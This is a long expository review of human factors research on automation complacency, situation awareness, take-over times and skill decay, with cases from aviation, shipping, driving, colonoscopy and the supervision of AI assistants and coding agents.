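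Safety filters can produce both kinds of error. A driver who accepts an unnecessary swerve by the car makes something like an error of commission. A driver who fails to brake because the car has not makes an error of omission. To avoid the first error, the driver has to judge a correction that lasts perhaps a second. The airline crew in Wiener and Curry's propeller case had to make a similar judgement and got it wrong.

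### When is it reasonable not to check?

Every check takes time that the operator could spend on something else. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that operators are complacent only if they check less often than an optimal observer would. Even an optimal observer will sometimes miss a failure, because nobody can look at everything at once, so a missed failure does not by itself show complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the word's use in accident investigations, quotes their further objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system.

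Suppose a check costs £1 of the operator's time and missing a failure costs £200. Checking is worthwhile when the probability of a failure is above 0.5%, because the expected loss from skipping the check is then more than £1. The operator should therefore check if the probability is 2%, which makes the expected loss £4, but get on with other work if it is 0.1%, which makes the expected loss 20p. At 0.1%, the operator will miss on average one failure for every thousand skipped checks, even though skipping was the right choice each time.

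An operator supervising a machine makes many such decisions, and a failure usually costs more the longer it lasts. Suppose each check still costs £1, an unnoticed failure costs £200 an hour, and the machine fails on average once in 100 hours. Checking every *T* hours costs 1/*T* pounds an hour. A failure lasts *T*/2 hours on average before the next check, so failures cost 0.01 × 200 × *T*/2 = *T* pounds an hour. The total, 1/*T* + *T*, is lowest when *T* = 1, so the operator should check once an hour.

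Now suppose engineers improve the machine so that it fails once in 10,000 hours. The same calculation gives a best interval of ten hours:

| The machine fails once in | Best interval between checks | Average time before the operator notices a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |

The second operator takes ten times as long as the first to notice a failure, even though both follow the best possible policy. An investigator who looked only at the delay could easily call the second operator complacent. The improved machine is still much better, because the combined cost of checks and failures falls from £2 an hour to 20p an hour.

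This objection weakens the usual interpretation of the 1993 experiment. A detection rate of 33% is not enough to call the participants complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense, because one would also have to know how often an optimal observer would have looked at the engines. That depends on how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a lapse in tracking or fuel management. But the objection doesn't explain why participants did no better with the less reliable machine. An optimal observer would look more often at a machine that misses 7 malfunctions in 16 than at one that misses 2, and would find more of its failures.

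Parasuraman and Manzey accept part of the objection. In their account, operators are complacent only if they monitor the system less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this has an observable effect on the system's performance. But in most workplaces, nobody has calculated the optimal rate.

The calculation is fairly easy for the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1997) reported that the antenna cable of its satellite navigation receiver came loose soon after departure. The receiver then estimated the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for drift from wind and current, and the autopilot kept steering by these estimates. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came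 to about $7 million.

The officers did check the ship's position every hour, but they plotted it from the same faulty receiver, so their plots could not reveal the error. The ship also had an independent radio navigation system, and comparing the two would have taken about a minute. Assuming the comparison cost $2 of an officer's time, it was worth making if it had more than a one in 3.5 million chance of preventing the grounding. The officers were therefore complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's strict standard.

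The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver was also badly designed. Its alarm was a series of chirps that lasted about a second, and afterwards only some small letters on the display showed that it had lost the satellite signal. Parasuraman and Riley, who call overreliance on automation "misuse", list several things that affect monitoring, including workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable its indicators are. A prominent warning would have made checking almost effortless.

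The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for the driver of a car with emergency braking. The driver could test the brakes' response directly only by driving at an obstacle, which would risk more harm than the test could prevent. It is therefore reasonable for the driver not to test them, and the car has to test itself and report faults clearly. But watching the road takes little effort, so this argument doesn't justify watching it less because the brakes will probably act.

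### Is "complacency" an explanation?

Some researchers object to the concept of complacency itself. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), and Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), criticised the field for relying on terms that sound scientific but explain very little. These terms included complacency and "situation awareness", an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Dekker and Hollnagel called such ideas folk models. They argued that researchers who use them replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem down, apply the labels to situations that have little in common, and make claims that cannot be proved wrong.

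An explanation of the *Royal Majesty* grounding could easily be circular in this way. Someone might say that the officers missed the fault because they were complacent, and then cite the missed fault as evidence of their complacency.

Prinzel says that researchers agree on neither what complacency is nor how to measure it, and quotes two definitions. Earl Wiener defined it in 1981 as a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". The coding manual for a US aviation incident database had defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance. In a 2012 paper cited by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones found that writers had variously tied complacency to boredom, overconfidence, contentment, workload and trust. She suggested that investigators ask instead whether people had perceived a risk and, if so, whether they had chosen to accept it.

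Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch used her approach in a study of near misses involving track workers. In accidents and incidents since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. Aerossurance points out that this figure depends on how consistently people applied the category, and that some may have used it as a convenient label. In a 2015 near miss close to Doncaster, a team had walked safely along a line that was open to trains, and assumed they could do so again after lunch. That description explains more than the word "complacency" does, because it identifies their mistaken belief and its source.

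In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that the three concepts in their title lead to testable predictions and are scientifically useful because researchers can measure them separately from performance. Workload, for example, can rise while performance stays the same.

Complacency can be tested as an explanation when researchers measure how often people look at a machine and compare that with a standard set in advance. The theory then makes a prediction that could prove false, that people who look less will miss more failures. There is no such test when an investigator infers complacency from the accident itself. In 1987 an airliner crashed at Detroit, killing 154 people, after the crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats. They had not used the checklist that would have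 reminded them, and the take-off warning system did not work. Prinzel gives this as an example of complacent reliance on automation, but the facts he reports do not show that the crew skipped the checklist because they were relying on a machine rather than because they were distracted or in a hurry.

### Checking the work of AI systems

Researchers have recently studied the same questions in AI systems. A language model can produce a fluent answer whether it is right or wrong, so checking the answer often means redoing some of the work. Moray and Inagaki's reasoning implies that this extra effort should make people check less, even if they understand that the model makes mistakes.

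For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people in office and professional jobs and collected 936 examples of how they used generative AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. John Lee and Moray had found a similar pattern with industrial automation three decades earlier. But the survey relied on people's memories of their own thinking and did not measure whether they had missed errors.

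Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those who saw only correct recommendations. All 44 had been trained to use AI, so the result agrees with the older finding that training does not prevent automation bias. Because no group worked unaided, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from correct advice helping.

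Supervising an AI agent, a program that takes a series of actions by itself, is closer to the classic monitoring task. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so approving fewer steps may not mean that they had become complacent.

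The experienced users may have switched from routinely approving steps to supervising more selectively, which would be sensible if most steps were harmless. They may also have given the agent harder work that needed more correction, and people who dislike supervising agents may have stopped using it before they became experienced. Records of approvals and interruptions are not enough to determine whether these users were complacent, because that depends on the harmful actions they failed to stop.

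## What does an operator lose by watching instead of acting?

An operator who notices at once that a machine has failed may still handle the failure badly, because taking over requires an up-to-date understanding of the situation. Human factors researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they no longer take part in moment-to-moment control and so are poorly prepared to resume it. To find out what these operators have lost, researchers need to measure what people know about a situation while they work.

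### Measuring situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots and other operators, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver approaching a parked sports car. The driver sees the angle of its front wheel (level 1), realises that the car might pull out (level 2) and expects to have to brake (level 3). A driver who sees the wheel but doesn't realise what its angle means has failed at level 2, and an eye tracker would not reveal that failure.

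Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, is a "freeze-probe" method. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions at all three levels. In a driving simulator, the experimenter might ask how fast the car ahead was going, whether the gap was closing and whether the driver would soon have to brake. The experimenter then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

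A freeze partly tests memory. Pilots who never memorise the fuel level, because the gauge is always in view, will do badly on a question about it even though they could have read it in a second. A few freezes can also miss a short lapse that falls between them.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method, which Francis Durso and colleagues introduced in 1998, operators answer questions while the task continues and the displays remain visible. The method measures the speed and accuracy of their answers, so operators get credit for knowing where to look. But a slow answer may mean only that the operator is busy. The questions can also change the awareness they are meant to measure, since a driver asked about the car behind will probably look in the mirror.

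Both methods score awareness separately from performance, which partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that the term merely relabels failure. A person can therefore score well on awareness and still take over badly.

### The 1995 navigation experiment

Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people doing a car navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations by applying stored rules. They compared five levels of control:

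1. The person decided without help.
2. The system recommended an option and the person decided.
3. The system acted if the person agreed.
4. The system acted unless the person vetoed its choice.
5. The system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with automation had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. Both effects were greater under full automation than at the intermediate levels. Participants who had used automation perceived the basic facts as well as the manual group did, but understood less well what those facts meant for their goals.

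A problem from the same researchers' earlier study shows how this can happen. In Endsley and Kiris (1993), *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, a driver is running late and can afford only four gallons of fuel. The options are as follows:

| Route | Fuel | Time | System's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
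| Main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

People who solve the problem themselves discover that the freeway is the fastest route and exceeds the fuel limit by only 0.2 gallons. Someone who watches the system choose the highway can read every figure without noticing this. Suppose the system then fails and the driver finds half a gallon of spare fuel in the boot. A driver who solved the problem knows immediately that the freeway is now possible, while one who only watched has to work out the route from the beginning.

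Endsley and Kiris explain their 1995 results in a similar way. When people make a decision themselves, they actively combine facts and compare them with a goal. If they watch a machine decide, they process the same information passively and end up with the facts but a weaker understanding of them.

The best support for this account is that only understanding suffered. If participants had stopped paying attention, they should have missed the basic facts too. But the experiment did not vary active processing separately from who made the decisions. The manual group had also just been making decisions without help, so recent practice may explain part of their advantage after the failure. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some participants justify each of the system's choices without making any themselves.

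The task was also about choosing routes, which is much slower than steering or braking. For control tasks, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites earlier evidence that people detect changes in a process faster and more reliably when controlling it than when monitoring it.

### Which parts of a task can a machine take over?

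Kaber and Endsley divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by giving each function to the person, the computer or both. These are five of the ten:

| Level | Generates options | Selects an option | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both |
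| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students used these levels in a task where coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for boxes that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, control returned to the student three times, for a minute each, to simulate the automation failing. In the other two, the task froze three times while the student answered questions about the situation.

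While the automation was working, participants dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, in which they chose which boxes to eliminate and the computer either helped or did it for them. They did worse when the computer also helped to generate options, perhaps because they had to consider its suggestions as well as their own.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) appears to describe the same experiment. In normal operation, automation helped most when it assisted with carrying out actions, but participants recovered worse from a failure if they had stopped carrying out actions themselves. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

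These results complicate the account from 1995. Participants had lower awareness when a machine made the choice in the navigation experiment, but higher awareness here. Workload may explain the difference. A person with more boxes than they can handle gains time to look around when the computer chooses, while a person choosing a route needs that time less. Recovery depended on whether participants had kept carrying out actions, so awareness did not predict it in any simple way.

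The one-minute returns to manual control tested how well people resumed the task, but not whether they would have noticed a failure themselves. One experiment with 30 students on an artificial task also can't establish a general rule. Later researchers have combined many experiments to test whether more automation makes recovery worse.

### Mode errors

Many machines respond differently to the same action depending on their mode, which is the function or setting currently active. A mode error is an action that would be correct in another mode but is wrong in the current one. De Winter and colleagues report that mode errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and can switch between them by itself.

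The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, as the US National Transportation Safety Board described it, fits this definition. The officers' hourly plots would have been sound while the receiver was using satellite signals, but after it changed modes the officers were only copying its growing error onto the chart.

A mode can also change the meaning of a command. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, lists the crash as a possible mode error in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the crew would have entered the right digits, "33", but descended almost four times as fast as they intended.

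Situation awareness in the ordinary sense may not prevent such errors. A crew can know their position, speed and destination and still be wrong about how the autopilot will respond to their next command.

### How long do drivers take to resume control?

Researchers have studied the return to manual control most thoroughly in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total. In each experiment, the car drove itself until an alert or an event on the road required the driver to take over. Take-over time ran from the alert or event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

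The experiments reported 520 average take-over times, one for each group or condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Condition | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reached its limit | +1.35 s |
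| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else* | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Receiving an alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound, compared with a visual alert only* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer experiments.

The effect of holding a device suggests that part of the delay is physical. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the alert. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel avoids this part of the delay.

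Take-over time is a poor measure of lost awareness, because drivers choose to take longer when they have more time. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Drivers who don't have to hurry may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slow take-over can be a careful one. A driver can also brake within a second without understanding what is happening. Some of the experiments found that drivers with little time or a high mental workload reacted quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too sharply.

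Zhang and colleagues state that their meta-analysis studied how quickly drivers take over, not how well. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang and colleagues, 2025), a newer systematic review, nevertheless credits it with finding that drivers take over better when they have more time. That finding appears in Zhang and colleagues' summary of an earlier review, by Radlmayr and Bengler (2015), which covered only eleven experiments.

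The averages may also understate how long take-overs take on the road. Drivers took over about a second faster on their second attempt, and 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people in more than one condition. On a real road, a driver's first take-over in months would probably be closer to the slower first attempt. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, and nearly all of the experiments used simulators, where a crash has no consequences. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents depend on the slowest drivers and that they cannot determine from their results how much time is safe.

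The meta-analysis also can't show how much of the 2.72 seconds comes from being out of the loop, because every experiment in it began with automated driving. Measuring that would require a comparison with people who were already driving manually when the same hazard appeared.

### When automation improves awareness

Automation can also improve awareness. De Winter and colleagues point to several studies in which automated driving did so, which can happen when drivers are motivated or have an incentive to stay attentive. They suggest that drivers who don't have to steer or control the speed have more visual and mental capacity for their surroundings. This explanation is consistent with the 1999 experiment, in which awareness was higher when the computer selected the options.

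This evidence weakens the claim that watching necessarily makes people less aware. How drivers use the attention that automation frees may matter more, since they can direct it to the road or to a phone. But staying motivated is much easier during an experiment than during months of uneventful commuting. The studies of complacency suggest that people with other things to do will gradually look away from a machine that keeps working. A driver who knows more about the surrounding traffic may also be no better prepared to take over, since recovery in the 1999 experiment depended on people having continued to carry out the actions themselves.

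### What can a driver lose while still steering?

Drivers with occasional assistance avoid much of this loss. They process the road actively because they have to perceive and understand it to steer. They also keep carrying out the task, which protected recovery in the 1999 experiment. However, they may misunderstand the assistance itself and how close they came to danger.

Operators may not know whether the assistance is on. De Winter and colleagues report that drivers can have trouble understanding which of a car's subsystems, such as lane keeping or emergency braking, are active. If a system rarely acts, drivers have few chances during ordinary driving to correct a mistaken belief about whether it is on.

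Drivers may also fail to notice that the machine has corrected them. The gradual braking filter described earlier requires 4 m/s² of braking when a car travelling at 20 m/s is 35 metres from an obstacle. If the driver brakes at 3 m/s², the filter adds the other 1 m/s². The driver feels the car slow down properly and may conclude that their own braking was enough. They would then have perceived the road correctly but misunderstood how safe their braking was, much as participants in the 1995 experiment knew the facts but understood them less well.

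The higher control ratings in Chaubey and colleagues' maze experiment are indirect evidence that people can miss such corrections. But participants gave one rating after each run, so they may have noticed individual corrections and approved of them.

A filter can cause mode errors too, because it has at least two modes, one that passes the person's input and one that changes it. In the earlier example, the 2019 lunar lander algorithm blocks the pilot's input of (−0.6, 0.3) because it conflicts with the machine's input of (0.5, 0.5). The pilot may think the lander needs a stronger command and push harder in the same direction, to (−1, 0.5). The algorithm blocks this input as well, because its inner product with the machine's input is still negative, at −0.25.

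If the lander's motion then changes the machine's input to (−0.2, 0.5), the inner product becomes 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 and the pilot's stronger input passes in full. This produces more thrust than the pilot wanted, although pushing harder would have made sense if the lander had been slow to respond. The sequence follows from the algorithm's rules, but finding out how often it happens would take an experiment.

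The end of an intervention can also cause trouble. The University of Michigan's *It's the Transitions…!* (2019), a project on shared steering, describes "automation surprises", which occur when a system acts in unexpected or unexplained ways or returns control without enough warning. Emergency braking can do both within a few seconds. The driver must then work out why the car braked and whether it has finished, while already responsible for what happens next. We can learn little about this moment from the take-over experiments, because Zhang and colleagues excluded studies in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel during automated driving.

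## Do operators lose skills they no longer practise?

An operator who understands a situation may still lack the skill to do what it requires. Warnings about "deskilling" usually combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a mastered skill fades when a person stops using it, which psychologists call skill decay. The second is that automation leaves operators with so little practice that their skills decay. Researchers can test the first claim in a laboratory by training people and then keeping them from practising. To test the second, they have to study people who are still working and who usually still get some practice.

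### How fast do unused skills fade?

The first researchers to study how skills fade without practice experimented on themselves. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes a psychologist, Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained for 11 days. Another, Hill, learned to type in five months of daily practice. He tested himself after 25 years without practice and again after 50 years, when he was over 80. These early experimenters usually fell short of their old level at first, but relearned the skill faster than they had learned it.

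Van Dusen and Schlosberg (1948) later tested groups of people on tasks combining perception and movement after much shorter breaks of 1, 7 or 28 days. Performance was significantly worse after 7 and 28 days, according to *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined results from 53 articles, mostly about laboratory experiments. They measured losses in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. If newly trained people average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, an average of 70 after a break is a loss of one standard deviation. They found the following losses:

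| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The losses are large but do not rise steadily with the length of the break. People who had stopped for one to three months did better than those who had stopped for a week, which forgetting alone can't explain. Each row combines studies of different tasks, so the skills in the 29–90 day row may have been easier to keep. Only three results come from breaks of more than a year.

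Arthur and colleagues put the loss of skill after a year without practice at 1.4 standard deviations. On a normal curve, a person that far below the average scores lower than about 92% of people. They instead conclude that the average person was performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which mistakes a rank for a proportion of performance. How much worse that person performs depends on the task.

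Arthur and colleagues also included tasks that involve little movement, such as memorising nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis using only skills that involve movement, the losses after short breaks were smaller. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports that appears to use nearly the same studies as Tatel's thesis, estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations per month, or about one standard deviation a year. After about 6.5 months, people had lost half the accuracy they gained in training. Losing half the speed they gained took about 13 months.

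These figures are averages for people who stopped practising after training, and may not apply to a pilot with thousands of hours of experience. Continuing to practise a skill after first mastering it, called overlearning, helps to preserve it. Arthur and colleagues cite a study in which people who had overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less. But only 17% of the results in their own analysis included information about overlearning, so they could not estimate its effect well.

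Estimates of skill loss after workplace training are also lower. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break. It is well established that unused skills fade, but they don't all fade at the same rate.

### Which skills last longest?

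Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), these pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

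Casner and colleagues see the same distinction in the rules for American pilots. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by looking out of the window, but can go only six months before losing the right to fly by instruments, which requires more thinking.

Reviewers of this research long agreed that people retain continuous tasks, such as steering, better than tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a pre-flight check. Arthur and colleagues list several possible reasons:

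- A continuous task contains more practice. A driver makes many steering corrections on every trip but starts the car only once.
- The parts of a continuous task may fit together better, which makes them easier to remember as a whole.
- Tests of fixed sequences may be more sensitive to small lapses. A pilot who forgets one step has made a clear error, while one who steers slightly less smoothly may still get a good score.

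In a continuous task, operators can also see what they need to do next. A driver who drifts left can see that they need to steer right, but a pilot who has forgotten a step may see nothing unusual.

Arthur and colleagues therefore expected continuous tasks to show less decay, but they found more: a loss of 1.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for fixed sequences. They suspected the mix of tasks was responsible. They had classed problem solving as continuous, and 85 of their 120 results for continuous tasks came from mainly mental tasks, compared with 24 of 58 for fixed sequences. Mental tasks showed greater losses (1.15) than physical ones (0.75).

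In Tatel's larger analysis, whether a task was continuous made little difference to how fast people lost accuracy, though it seemed to matter for some other measures. The evidence that people retain physical control longer than the mental skills that accompany it is stronger than the evidence that they retain continuous tasks in general longer than procedures.

In Arthur and colleagues' analysis, people also lost more skill when the later test took place in different conditions from the training (2.07 standard deviations) than when the conditions were the same (0.94). The larger figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four results, but it is still a reason for caution about operators who practise in calm conditions and need the skill in an emergency.

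### Relearning and the first attempt

Skill decay is less serious in work that allows a warm-up, because relearning is fast. A surgeon returning from a research post can operate under supervision for a few weeks. But an operator whose automation has just failed may have only one attempt, with no chance to relearn the skill first.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to measure retention separately from relearning. If an experimenter gives people ten trials after a break and averages their scores, relearning during the later trials can hide a very poor first trial, which is the one that matters for emergency skills.

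Skills that are rarely used can fade even without automation. Tatel cites a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they were certified. Most of them had probably had little reason to use these skills.

Even infrequent practice appears to help. In Tatel's analysis, people who had occasional opportunities to perform a task during the break lost accuracy about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly. The analysis found no such benefit for speed. This gives some support to Bainbridge's remedy of hands-on practice, although she wanted it in every shift.

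### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots are the most thoroughly studied operators who may be losing a skill to automation. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Matthew Ebbatson (2009) gave pilots a challenging manual flying task, and a qualified examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew it poorly. Performance depended significantly on how much the pilots had recently flown by hand, and less on how much they had done so over their careers. Recent practice particularly affected how well they controlled airspeed.

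Ebbatson also analysed the pilots' control movements, because an aircraft's path can hide differences in skill. Two pilots may keep equally close to the correct path, one with a few smooth movements and the other with constant corrections. Bainbridge had described the same difference between experienced and inexperienced plant operators.

Ebbatson gives the example of an Airbus A321 approaching East Midlands airport in good weather. The pilots had switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust to fly the approach by hand, but left on the flight director, which shows a pilot which way to steer. They had not selected its approach mode, so it didn't prompt them to descend and the aircraft was slightly too high. They then switched off the flight director too. The pilot could not hold a steady approach, lost too much speed and struck the aircraft's tail on the runway. Investigators found that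 inadequate manual flying contributed significantly to the accident.

Even so, the accident doesn't show that the pilot's skill had decayed. An investigator can see that a pilot flew badly, but needs an earlier measurement to know whether that pilot once flew well. Also, the trouble began with a mode error, which even a highly skilled pilot can make.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a larger study, in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand using "raw data", meaning the basic instruments without a flight director. The researchers grouped the pilots by rank and by whether they flew short-haul or long-haul routes. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

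The study's comparison does not isolate the effect of automation, although its subtitle says that automation "erodes" fine-motor flying skills. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even if they flew every approach by hand.

### Hand-flying and the thinking that goes with it

Casner and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about hand-flying. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a realistic simulator. All had learned to fly on raw data, but only two practised it at least sometimes. The pilots flew with full automation, by hand with a flight director, and by hand on raw data.

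The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During arrivals, they missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 1 of 48 occasions with full automation, and on 5 of 48 in each of the two manual conditions. This difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble after an abandoned landing, when they had to climb away and do several things quickly. In one of the manual conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

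The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and shows the aircraft on a map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained in this method, but none had kept practising it. Only one completed the flight without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude.

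All but one of the pilots tuned the beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so forgetting how to work the radio equipment doesn't explain these errors. The serious errors came later, when pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

The researchers also disabled the cockpit's failure warnings without telling the pilots, then introduced three instrument faults:

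| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

A stall warning means the wings are close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots whose airlines gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because that practice covered only a few familiar faults.

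Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-flying skill lasts fairly well after thorough training, while the thinking needed for manual flight is easily forgotten. This agrees with Mengelkoch's results and the greater losses for mental tasks in Arthur and colleagues' analysis. Differences in measurement may help explain why Ebbatson and *Flying the Needles* found more trouble with hand-flying. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 10 knots or 300 feet, whereas Ebbatson measured small changes in how a pilot moved the controls, so a pilot could become less smooth and still stay within Casner's limits.

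The pilots had spent years watching the flight management computer navigate, and this might have kept them in practice at following a route. To test this, the researchers asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to flying made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings after the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the computer's navigation lose the ability to navigate without it.

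It is plausible that active monitoring can preserve mental skills. But pilots who were always weaker at navigation may also find it harder to stay interested. With only 16 people, a few who did very badly can also produce a high correlation.

### Does automation cause the loss?

None of these studies of pilots can show whether skills were lost, because they compared pilots at one point in time. Casner and colleagues had no earlier test results for the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Their pilots may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults, and three of the 16 did not report considerable training in diagnosis when they learned to fly.

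Pilots also partly choose how much they practise. Those who fly well by hand may enjoy it more and switch off the autopilot more often, which would link recent practice to good performance even if nobody had lost any skill. Recent practice matters more than the career total, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because a lifelong preference for hand-flying should show up in the total too. But a pilot who has lost confidence for some other reason, such as poor health, might fly worse and also avoid flying by hand.

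To find out whether automation causes skill loss, researchers would start by testing operators who had already mastered the skill, without automation. They would then randomly assign them to work with more or less automation for several months and repeat the test. Random assignment would prevent better operators from choosing the group with more practice, and the first test would distinguish a lost skill from one that people never had. The researchers would also need to record each person's first attempt separately and track how quickly performance recovered.

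Such a study would be expensive, and an airline could hardly ask some of its crews to let their skills decline. But it could offer randomly chosen crews extra manual practice in a simulator and compare them with the rest. This would show whether more practice improves skill, but not how much skill crews had already lost to automation.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the video and help the doctor spot them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured how well doctors performed without AI, both before AI was introduced and after they had begun using it regularly.

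Ynetnews's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to take place with or without it. The study included 1,443 patients and compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the change with those from the three months after.

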